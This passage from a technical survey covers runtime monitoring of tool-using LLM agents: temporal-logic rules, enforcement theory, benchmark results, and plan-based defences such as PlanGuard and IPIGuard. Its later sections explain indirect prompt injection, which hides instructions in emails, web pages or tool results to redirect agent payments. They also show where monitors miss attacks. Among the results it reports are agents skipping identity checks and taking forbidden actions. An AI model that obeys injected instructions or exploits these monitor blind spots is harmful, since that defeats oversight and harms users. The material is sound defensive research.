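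Tool names are less informative when one tool does many things. A coding agent may run its tests and delete a directory with the same shell tool, so the label has to depend on the command. It should also depend on the result. If the first refund call fails and the retry succeeds, the trace contains two refund calls but the customer receives one payment. A mapping that ignores results turns this trace into V L P R R C, which causes a false alarm. Labelling failed calls separately can let the retry pass.

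Messages are harder to compare because the same step can be worded in different ways. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, face this problem because they test agents only through the chat window. They use a language model to read all the recorded sessions, write a shared list of activities and assign each reply to one of them. Requests for a "reservation code", a "booking reference" and a "confirmation number" are all assigned to the same activity.

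A message often needs more than one label, since an agent may list three available colours and ask which one the customer wants in one reply. In the traces that Li and colleagues studied, around 70 messages contained more than one action. They record such actions as unordered, so an alignment that respects partial orders can use them without assuming an order.

Labels can also be too broad for the rule a monitor needs to check. One label in the retail vocabulary covers asking for a missing detail, offering a choice and requesting authorisation for a change, so a trace with that label doesn't show that the customer authorised anything. Agreement between labellers won't reveal this problem. The two labelling instances had an overlap of 0.982, which rose to 0.986 when Li and colleagues merged all 24 labels into one. They also had no human labels to compare against, so they could show only that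 the labelling was repeatable, not that it was correct.

Other methods need less manual preparation. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups an agent's model calls by their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task, and treats each group as one activity. *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for smartphone agents, uses a language model to match the trace directly to a graph of the task. On 100 traces, the model's matches agreed with those of human annotators in 93% of cases, with a kappa of 0.86.

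Logs from several systems need a common format before they can be compared with the model. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that records with the same structure may still differ in meaning. One payment system might log "refund" when it receives the request and another when the money leaves the account. An alignment would treat these two events as the same step.

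Labelling errors can make a sound run appear to deviate from the model. If the labeller mistakes the policy check for another order lookup, the run appears to skip P and include an extra L. Longer runs are more likely to contain such errors. If 98% of steps are labelled correctly and errors are independent, about 10% of sound five-step runs and 64% of sound fifty-step runs would contain at least one wrong label. *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs* (2022) describes a partial remedy in which the log records several possible labels for an event, with their probabilities, and the search for the optimal alignment takes those probabilities into account.

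## Can expected behaviour be written as rules?

Much expected behaviour can be written as separate rules, such as "no refund before a policy check", which don't have to cover the whole task. Rules permit whatever they don't forbid, whereas a process model treats every step it doesn't contain as a deviation. Rules therefore leave more room for unusual but sound runs. However, a monitor that relies on them misses any fault that no rule covers.

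### Temporal logic and the DECLARE templates

Linear temporal logic adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, some of which never stop. An agent's run does stop, so monitors use a version for finite traces. Each operator makes a claim about one step of the trace and the steps after it:

| Operator | True at a step if |
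|---|---|
| always a | a holds at this step and at every later one |
| eventually a | a holds at this step or at a later one |
| next a | there is a next step and a holds there |
| a until b | b holds at this step or a later one, and a holds at every step before that |
| a weak-until b | the same, except that b need not happen if a holds to the end |

A run satisfies a rule if the rule is true at the first step.

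DECLARE, a language for business processes that Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented in 2007, spares people from writing such formulas themselves. It offers named templates, and the user only fills in the steps. Here are five for the refund agent, where E is a call that exports the customer list:

| Template | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The agent verifies the customer's identity | eventually V |
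| Absence | The agent never exports the customer list | always not E |
| Precedence | No refund before a policy check | (not R) weak-until P |
| Response | A confirmation follows every refund | always (R → eventually C) |
| Count | At most one refund | not eventually (R and next eventually R) |

V L R C and V L R P C break the precedence rule, and V L P R R C breaks the count rule. V L P R C and L V P R C both pass, since no rule restricts the order of V and L. V L P also passes. In that run the agent checks the policy, finds that the customer isn't owed anything and declines, whereas an alignment with the two valid runs would count R and C as skipped. But the rules also pass V P R C, where the agent never looked up the order, and L P R V C, where it verified the customer's identity after paying. Catching each of these two errors requires another precedence rule.

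Some rule languages work with consecutive events instead. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) borrows its notation from the testing of computer chips. In its Python package, Oroboro, "a >> b + c" means that if a happens, b must be the next event and c the one after that. The paper applies this to a tutorial system from Google in which a weather agent hands greetings and farewells to two helper agents. One rule requires the greeting agent to say hello in its first call and return control in its second. None of the ten runs broke a rule when all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but three of ten did when the two helpers used a small Llama model. In the failure shown in the paper, the greeting agent handed control to itself instead of back to the weather agent. This mistake caused two alarms because the second handover started the same rule again.

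Rules about consecutive events suit a handover, but they are too strict for most procedures. If a rule required the confirmation to be the next call after a refund, the monitor would flag an agent that looked up the customer's email address in between.

### Rules about arguments and results

Rules that refer only to step names can't handle the earlier example of two refunds in one session. A single policy check satisfies the precedence rule for both refunds, and the count rule flags the second.

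*AgentLTL* solves this with variables that stand for values in the trace, such as order numbers. The precedence rule becomes "for every order o, no refund of o before a policy check for o". The program collects the order numbers from the trace and checks the rule separately for each one. Other rules can test a call's arguments or result, count calls, or limit the number of steps between two calls.

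A rule of this kind is automatically satisfied when there are no values to insert into it. *AgentLTL* reports this problem with a rule that every file path and function name in an answer must come from a file the agent had opened. Three models answered 160 questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. With the standard prompt, the two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but none of their correct answers satisfied the rule. When a stricter prompt told the models to say they didn't know if they lacked evidence, more runs satisfied the rule, mostly because a refusal contains no names to check.

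Small differences in how a rule is defined also change which runs it flags. *AgentLTL* has a ready-made test, Before(P, R), for whether the first policy check comes before the first refund, and it is false if either is absent. It would therefore flag the run in which the agent rightly declined the refund, while the DECLARE precedence rule accepts that run.

### Scoring a run

*AgentLTL* gives every rule a weight and computes a compliance score:

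compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose that the refund agent's precedence rule has a weight of 4 and the other four rules have a weight of 3 each. V L R P C then scores 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. The rules in the paper's benchmark fall into six layers:

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent called the right tool at a fork and not the other one | 2.0 |
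| Prompt arguments | Arguments taken directly from the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
| Global order | The whole reference sequence appears in order | 4.0 |
| Pairwise order | One particular call comes before another | 3.0 |
| Call counts | The agent called each tool the right number of times | 3.0 |
| Exact arguments | All arguments are correct, including computed ones | 1.0 |

The last layer has the lowest weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong.

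The benchmark has 12 workflow templates with loops, branches and lists, each at five levels of difficulty. The tools have meaningless names and do simple arithmetic on whole numbers. For each task, a program executes the procedure, records the correct sequence of 2 to 50 calls, and turns it into rules. Seven models made 360 runs each in three settings. In the first, the monitor only scored the finished run. In the second, called block-and-warn, it blocked a violating call and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, called soft-block, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

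| Model | Compliance: scoring only | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: scoring only | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
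| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for all but two of the seven models, and those two already complied best. Agents repeated a blocked call unchanged after only about 1% of warnings about order and 4% of warnings about arguments. But better compliance often came with worse answers. The share of correct answers fell for five models, and the average rose by two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained so much.

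Soft-block produced the lowest compliance for three models (four according to the paper's text, but three according to its figures) and the fewest correct answers for five. Ending the run prevents the agent from recovering. *AgentLTL* offers no general account of when blocking helps or hurts.

Global order was the weakest area for every model, with pass rates from 11% to 69%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of these checks but answered 94% of the tasks correctly. The paper attributes many of the failures to agents batching calls that were meant to run one after another. Several templates apply a tool to every item in a list and add up the results. Batching those calls would give the same total, so some of the recorded order violations are probably harmless.

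The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. After training with a reward that combined compliance, correct answers and similarity to the reference run, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 57% of the benchmark correctly, up from 13%, and its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

### Enforcing rules while the agent writes a call

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, prevents violations instead of scoring them. Its rules use five main predicates:

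- Forall: every call to a tool meets a condition
- Exists: at least one such call takes place
- Before: if the agent makes a certain call, another call must have come earlier
- After: if the agent makes a certain call, another must follow
- Seq: both calls take place, in the given order

Before is conditional, like DECLARE's precedence template, so it accepts a run without a refund. Seq would reject that run.

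A rule's conditions can refer to arguments, earlier results and the current state of the tools' data. For example, one rule for an online shop requires the agent to search for the customer by email address before opening an order. The search must find a customer, and that customer must own the order. A rule that checked only the names of the steps would accept an agent that identified one customer and then opened another customer's order.

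Combining these predicates requires care. To require V, then P, then R, a developer might write "P before R" and "V before P". The second rule also applies when there is no refund, so it would stop an agent from looking up the returns policy for an anonymous visitor with a general question.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the run could satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call. With open-weight models, it discards the call's text and has the model write another call from the same point. Commercial models don't let outside software do this, so Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. If repeated attempts fail, the agent receives an error message and no real call runs.

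The tests used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Safe completion in this table means the agent finished the task and obeyed the rules throughout.

| Model | Domain | Obeyed the rules: alone | With Agent-C | Safe completion: alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
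| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C never executes a call that breaks its rules, and they don't show that the rules capture the whole policy. The safe-completion figures are more informative, and they rose in every case. In the experiment that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, blocking bad actions did little for the task as a whole. One difference is that Agent-C gets the model to replace a rejected call with a permitted one. In 17 retail scenarios where the customer tried to get something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

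With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. Sending the whole prompt again is less effective than rewriting from the same point. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-8B safely completed 42% with rewriting and 37% with repeated prompts, which also produced 14 times as many discarded tokens.

### When the trace lacks the evidence

Metric first-order temporal logic adds time limits to rules with variables. It can express "no data export without a consent given in the last 24 hours", or "no more than two changes to the same device within six hours". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this logic detects attacks in existing recordings, using five general rules. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, paying,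 sending data out, or changing settings and devices.

They replayed two sets of recordings through MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one, and the rules flagged the last step in 347 of them (72%). AgentDojo tests agents with malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data. The rules flagged 1,354 of its 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70%), but also 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29%). At those rates, if 5% of runs were successful attacks and the rest had no attack, about 11% of the flagged runs would be attacks.

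The false alarms occur because none of the AgentDojo runs records an approval, so the rule "no payment without an approval" flags every payment. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, which involve paying people, the five rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs. Neither set of recordings has timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test the timed rules only on logs they had written themselves.

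Narrower rules did better where the trace contained the data they needed. One allows a payment only if the payee already appears as a sender or recipient in the account's records. Compared with the general payment rule on the banking tasks, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection fell from 79% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15% to 11% and detection from 43% to 39%.

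These rules are only as reliable as the records they use. Kekatos and colleagues found that an attacker could plant text that made an unknown payee look familiar. In their tests, accepting only values returned by lookups the agent itself had requested prevented this without reducing detection.

AgentDojo contains no approvals because its user sends only one message. In τ-bench, where customers can reply, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain a user's permission before the agent changes anything. That permission is in the conversation and not in a tool call, so a monitor that reads only tool calls will miss it. Agent-C's developers therefore added a tool whose only function is to record that the customer has agreed. A rule can require a call to that tool, but it can't establish that the customer actually agreed.

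### Rules extracted from an agent's instructions

Many agents already have their rules in writing, in the system prompt. AgentPex, the tool described in *Willful Disobedience*, uses a language model to turn that prompt and the tool descriptions into a checklist. It extracts four kinds of rule:

- what the agent may say and in what form
- which steps must come before, after or together with others
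- which pairs of consecutive calls the prompt forbids
- which arguments each tool accepts

The model is instructed to include only rules the text states explicitly. For the τ²-bench airline agent, it produced 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps. AgentPex also predicts a plan from the user's request. Other model calls then score the trace from 0 to 100 against each set of rules. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on the most important sets, so good results elsewhere can't offset a serious failure.

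AgentPex checked 424 customer-service runs by three older models. This test produced the result mentioned earlier, that 48 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with perfect scores broke rules. Ranking the models by their total number of violations would have been misleading, because the most common violation was minor. In it, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. Claude did this 449 times, GPT-4.1 did it 29 times and o4-mini never did. But o4-mini was the only model that changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times.

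The evidence on extraction errors is encouraging but limited. The researchers took one rule from each of ten extracted sets and checked it against the prompt. Nine were fully supported, and one had lost a condition. They also took ten passages from prompts and found all but one, which concerned data formatting, in the extracted rules. A lost condition could cause many false alarms. If "refunds above $500 need a manager's approval" became "refunds need a manager's approval", the monitor would flag every small refund made without approval.

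The researchers also read 13 violations that AgentPex had reported under the output rules and found no false alarms. With so few cases, the true share of false alarms could still be about one in five. They scored each run only once, so it is unclear how much the judges' verdicts would vary on a second scoring. Checking a run took nine model calls and 139 seconds on average and cost about two cents, which is affordable for finished runs but too slow for approving each call the agent makes.

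Agent-C combines machine-written rules with exact checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B then safely completed 42% of the tasks, the same as with the hand-written rules. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. The test covered only one policy and one agent, and other evidence is less favourable. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of machine translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That task is harder because the translation has to describe the whole planning problem rather than a few constraints.

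### Exact verdicts and incomplete rules

A formal rule gives the same verdict every time. Kekatos and colleagues ran their STAC rules on MonPoly and three other monitors, and all four flagged the same 347 attacks. Each alarm also identifies the broken rule and the call that broke it, so staff can check it easily and the agent has something specific to correct.

The labels that the rules use are less precise. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into risk types by keywords in the tools' names. Their first version counted some unrelated Slack tools as approvals because the letters "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also occur in "Slack". After corrections, the keyword labels matched hand labels for 47 of 54 tools. When the team tried other ways of sorting the tools, the false-alarm rate on AgentDojo ranged from 26% to 44%.

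Faults outside the rules go unnoticed, however reliable the monitor is. In the 136 STAC attacks that it missed, the last step, such as an edit to a spam filter or calendar, didn't belong to any of the five risk types. Rules about actions also can't detect harm that lies in the meaning of a text. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records with many privacy leaks and much unsafe advice, the five rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. A tool that extracts only explicit rules from a prompt also can't find unwritten norms that staff may follow, such as not refunding the same customer for a "lost" parcel every week.

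Rules can also be too strict. In one of the airline runs, a customer with seven bookings asked the agent to find and cancel duplicates, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex marked the run down partly because the agent said the new itinerary made more sense, which broke a rule against subjective comments. *Willful Disobedience* points out that prompts rarely separate binding rules from advice, and that too many minor alerts would wear out the people who read them. Someone who knows the business can separate binding rules from advice when writing the rules. *AgentLTL* lets the rule writer give each rule a severity level, so that the monitor only logs a subjective comment but blocks a refund to the wrong account.

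## When can a monitor know that a step is missing?

A monitor can detect a wrong action as soon as the agent proposes it, but a step that seems to be missing may still come later in the run. Some forms of rule let the monitor confirm an omission before the run ends.

### Safety, liveness and three verdicts

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Every run that breaks a safety property has a prefix that no continuation can repair. The prefix V L R, for example, breaks "no refund before a policy check". No prefix can refute a liveness property such as "a confirmation follows every refund", because every prefix has some continuation that satisfies it.

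Many procedures contain both kinds of requirement. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of Alpern and Schneider's theorem that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. If the policy is "check before each refund and confirm afterwards", a monitor can judge during the run whether each check came before its refund, but it has to leave open whether each confirmation will follow.

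Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts for a run in progress. A rule is violated if no continuation of the run so far can satisfy it, and satisfied if every continuation does. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. They argue that having only two verdicts would be misleading, because a rule that the program can no longer break would look the same as one that it hasn't broken yet. In their example, a program must not call "spawn" before "init". The monitor they derive for this rule has three states, one for each verdict, and reaches a definite verdict at the earliest possible step. With R in place of "spawn" and V in place of "init", the same monitor checks that the refund agent never pays anyone before verifying their identity.

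For the correct run V L P R C, the verdicts develop as follows:

| Rule | After V L | After V L P R | After V L P R C | Once the run is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent verifies the customer's identity | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| No refund before a policy check | Not yet known | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| At most one refund | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Satisfied |
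| A confirmation follows every refund | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Satisfied |

The last two rules have the same verdicts in this run, but a second refund would immediately break the limit of one refund, whereas no call the agent makes can break the confirmation rule. That rule stays open even after C, because the agent could issue another refund and not confirm it. When the run ends, every rule about the trace that is still open gets a final verdict. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for a rule of the same form as the confirmation rule, that every request is eventually acknowledged, but their theory concerns systems that run forever.

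"Not yet known" covers different situations. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a finer scheme, in which a safety rule that the run hasn't broken is "presumably true" and a required event that hasn't happened is "presumably false". A monitor could use the second label to list a confirmation as outstanding without raising an alarm. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the inconclusive verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. The method guarantees that the prediction is eventually correct and that confidence then keeps growing. This guarantee is probably of little use for a five-step refund, which may be over before the prediction settles.

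### Turning an omission into a violation

The most useful technique is to tie the required step to a later one. The rule "no refund before an identity check" requires a check only if the agent is going to issue a refund. If the agent has done only L and P when it proposes the refund (R), the monitor can detect the missing identity check (V) as an order violation and hold the refund. This works for most checks, since a check usually protects some later action.

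The rule must cover the earliest action that needs protection. If showing order details to a stranger is already a privacy breach, V must come before L, and a rule that only protects R takes effect too late. The rule must also cover every way of performing the action. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes this point about a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The ban works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the system can send a message, and some of these may be hard to find. Similarly, a refund agent might be able to pay a customer with a goodwill voucher without calling the refund tool.

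C is the last step in the refund procedure, so no later step can show that it is missing, but a deadline can. "At most two other calls between a refund and its confirmation" is a safety property, and a third such call violates it. A deadline can also be set in minutes. Bauer and colleagues extend their three verdicts to events with timestamps, and note that counting steps cannot replace a clock because any number of other events may occur in the same interval.

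A deadline counted in calls never expires if the agent stops making calls, while one set in minutes may expire just because the email server is slow. A tight deadline of either kind also flags correct runs, much like a rule that requires C as the very next call.

A monitor can also wait until the agent says it has finished and check the trace for completeness before releasing the result. If a refund has no confirmation, the monitor holds back the final reply and tells the agent what is outstanding, so the agent can still send it. (*AgentLTL* leaves rules of this kind to an evaluation after the run.)

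To know that a step is missing, a monitor needs a clear sign that the run is over. The software around the model can detect when the model replies instead of calling a tool, but in a chat that reply may only be a question to the customer. One solution is to make the agent close each case with a tool call. "Never close a case with an unconfirmed refund" is then an ordinary safety rule, and the monitor can block any call that would break it. An agent that crashes or runs out of budget never makes the closing call, so the software should run the same check whenever a session ends.

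When nothing depends on a step, as with C, a monitor can establish that it is missing only at a deadline or at the end of the run. Deadlines matter most in long runs. If an agent processes 200 refunds overnight and the monitor checks only at the end, the first customer could be left without a confirmation until morning.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that detects a missing step doesn't make that step happen. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before a violation, and modelled them as security automata. The automaton reads each step before the program executes it. If the current state has a transition for that step, the automaton follows it; otherwise, the monitor halts the program. The rule "no refund (R) before a policy check (P)" needs two states, one before P and one after it, and the first has no transition for R.

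These monitors have no information about future steps. They also can't accept an unacceptable prefix on the chance that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop first. Schneider proved from these limits that they can enforce only safety properties. In one example, a seller who has received a payment may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce that restriction, but the seller can still stop without delivering. Similarly, a monitor can block every call after R except C. This keeps the agent from moving on to other work but doesn't make it send the confirmation. Schneider also found that letting a monitor notify the program of its error instead of halting it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

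A monitor can enforce a deadline counted in steps by halting the program, since a halted program takes no more steps. This doesn't work for deadlines in seconds, because time continues after the program halts. Halting the refund agent before its third call would therefore satisfy the two-call limit, but the customer would still have no confirmation. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) defines such rules more strictly. Under its definition, a program that must release a resource within ten steps doesn't comply if it stops after eight without releasing it.

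Ligatti and colleagues also studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions, insert new ones, or do both. They call the last kind edit automata. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run immediately, these abilities add nothing, and every kind of monitor they studied can enforce only safety properties. But if the output only has to be equivalent to a valid run, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs by holding actions back until the whole sequence is valid and then releasing them. In their example, a buyer must pay for any apples taken, and the automaton lets the taking and the payment through together.

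For the refund agent, this would mean holding R until the agent proposes C and then executing both, so no money would move if C never came. But an agent reads the result of each call before it writes the next one, and the edit-automata model leaves results out. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) notes that in many real systems an action must return a result before the program can continue. Ligatti and Reddy point out that even a two-line program that reads an input and prints it falls outside the earlier model.

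If the refund call returned nothing, the agent would wait and never reach C. The monitor could return a message that the refund is pending, but then the confirmation couldn't include a payment reference. A false report of success would be worse, because the agent might pass it on to the customer.

Ligatti and Reddy propose a more realistic model, in which the monitor answers every action or result with one action or result of its own. When a program asks to shut down the computer, for instance, the monitor can show a confirmation dialog first and carry out the shutdown only if the user agrees. This amounts to inserting a missing step. Whether it would work for the refund agent depends on which step is missing and who needs its result:

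- **Confirmation (C).** The monitor can send a standard message with the order number and amount from the trace, since no later step uses the result. The customer may get two messages if the agent then sends its own. Ligatti and colleagues find that insertion suits actions that can be repeated without harm, and waiting until the end of the run avoids the duplicate altogether.
- **Policy check (P).** The monitor can run the check, but the agent chose the refund amount without seeing the result. If the policy sets a 15% restocking fee, executing the original refund would pay too much, even though the trace would read V L P R C. The monitor should instead return the result of the check, state that the refund did not go through, and let the agent decide again.
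- **Identity check (V).** The monitor can't complete this step if it needs an answer that only the customer has. Ligatti and colleagues mention passwords and secret keys as data that a monitor may be unable to produce.

Existing agent monitors are far from enforcing whole procedures. In the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, the guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a run.

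### Steps that only some runs need

In some runs, leaving out a step is correct. A completeness check that required C in every run would flag an agent that rightly declines a refund after V L P. The rule "a confirmation follows every refund" avoids this error by requiring C only after R. The rule should apply only if the refund call succeeded, because if the payment failed there is no refund to confirm.

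A monitor can detect that a conditional step is missing only if it can determine whether the condition held. This is easy when the condition depends on an argument of the agent's tool call. If refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, the monitor can read the amount in the proposed refund and check for any required approval before letting the call through.

A missing step is harder for a monitor to detect when the step is required only under a condition that the agent has to look up. Suppose refunds to accounts with a fraud warning need approval, and the agent refunds such an account without opening its record. The agent has skipped both the lookup and the approval, but the approval rule raises no alarm because the trace contains no warning. To catch this, the rule writer can require the lookup before every refund, or the monitor can read the record itself. The benchmark in *AgentLTL*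 doesn't have this problem because its rules already specify the correct branch for each task, but a monitor for live runs doesn't have that information.

A monitor sometimes can't observe the condition that makes a step necessary. A policy might require a photo when an item arrives damaged, but if the customer describes the damage in a chat message, a monitor that reads only tool calls can't detect that the photo was required. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds the verdict "undefined" for cases where, given what the monitor can observe, no continuation could satisfy or violate the rule. Unlike "not yet known", this verdict won't change if the monitor waits. For the damaged item, the operator would have to give the monitor access to the messages or ask a person to check them.

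## Can the expected steps be worked out from the user's request?

The expected steps can often be worked out from the user's request, at least in outline. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a particular file, the assistant must read the file and then send money. A language model can write such a plan before the run starts, and a monitor can treat departures from it as suspect. Nobody has to write rules for each task, which helps with general-purpose assistants because their operators can't foresee every request. The approach fails when the agent learns only midway what the task involves, and it is much better at catching extra steps than missing ones.

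### Planning before the agent reads outside data

Most of this research aims to stop prompt injection. In the indirect form, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The language model receives this material and the user's request as one body of text and may follow the hidden instructions as if the user had written them. A plan made before the agent reads any outside data can't contain the attacker's steps, so an injected action tends to stand out.

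*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) tests a simple way to work out the expected steps from the user's request. A separate planner is given only the request and the list of tools, and returns a set of expected calls with their arguments. The monitor allows a proposed call if it exactly matches one of these, and blocks it if its tool isn't in the set. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, another language model decides whether the difference is harmless.

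That last check matters because a planner and an agent often write the same thing differently, for example "last_week" and "lastweek". On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks, exact matching alone gave false-alarm rates of 27% for one type of attack and 38% for the other. The extra check reduced these to 1% and 3%. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 73% to zero, even though the agent's prompt included an instruction to obey any command in a tool result.

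However, InjecAgent is an easy test for this method because its user tasks take a single step and an injected action usually needs a tool that the request gives no reason to use. The language model that judges the arguments also reads the agent's reasoning, which the attacker's text may have influenced. PlanGuard doesn't put the expected calls in order, so it would accept a refund issued before the policy check.

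### IPIGuard's tool dependency graph

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also plans the order of the calls. Its planner receives the request, the tool descriptions and trusted background such as the user's profile. It returns a graph of tool calls, partially ordered by arrows that lead from each call to any call that needs its result.

Many arguments are unknown at this stage. If a customer asks for a refund on their latest order, the planner can include steps to look up the order and then pay the refund, but it doesn't have the order number or the amount. It marks these as unknown and notes their data types. The agent then works through the graph, following the arrows. Before each call with unknown arguments, a language model fills them in from earlier results.

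IPIGuard lets the agent add calls to the graph during the run, but only to query tools, which retrieve information, and not to command tools, which change something. If a message refers to a web page, the agent may add a call that opens the page, but it can't add a payment. An and colleagues argue that extra reading is safe even if an attacker prompted it. This is mostly true, but a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

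The case is harder when the user's task and the injected task need the same tool. Suppose the user wants to pay a bill, and the bill contains a hidden instruction to send money to another account. The plan already includes a payment, so the attacker only has to change the payee. IPIGuard instructs the model to put any instructions it finds in tool results into a new call and leave the planned one unchanged. IPIGuard doesn't execute the new call, but returns a fake report that it succeeded. The model then fills in the planned payment as if it had already carried out the attacker's instruction.

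On the 97 tasks and 629 attack cases of AgentDojo, IPIGuard reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on GPT-4o-mini from 13.2% to 0.7%. With IPIGuard, the agent completed 67% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 68% undefended. Under attack, it completed 59%, compared with 54% undefended. The next table shows what each part of IPIGuard contributes against the strongest of the four attacks.

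| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 50% | 27.2% |
| Fixed graph only | 53% | 42% | 3.2% |
| Graph that can grow | 65% | 52% | 4.8% |
| Fixed graph with fake calls | 52% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Both additions | 69% | 57% | 0.6% |

The fixed graph stops most attacks by itself, but it lowers the share of tasks the agent completes by about 15 percentage points. Letting the graph grow recovers nearly all of that loss. The full system completed 67% of tasks in one experiment and 69% in another, a difference of two tasks. IPIGuard more than doubled input tokens and increased the average time per task from 7 to 14 seconds.

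Some requests don't give enough information to work out every step in advance. If a user asks the agent to read a to-do list and pay the bills on it, the payments depend on outside text, and IPIGuard won't add them to the plan. An and colleagues think users should avoid such requests because they invite injection. That may be good advice, but it rules out a lot of the work people want to delegate.

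### When results change the task

IPIGuard reduces the number of completed tasks only slightly, partly because it was tested on AgentDojo. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. The tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday chores, and take 7.1 steps on average. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

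They tested several defences that restrict what the agent may do, here with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 7% | 1.7% |
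| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then has a model review departures | 30% | 0.8% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this means little here because the agent completed no tasks. Tool Filter usually removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were needed later. Progent could adapt in principle, but it had trouble assigning permissions among so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful.

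AgentDyn is a worst case by design, and AgentDojo is close to a best case. Neither measures how often real requests force a change of plan. Li, Wen and colleagues didn't test IPIGuard, but it would presumably fail whenever the new step is a command, such as logging in.

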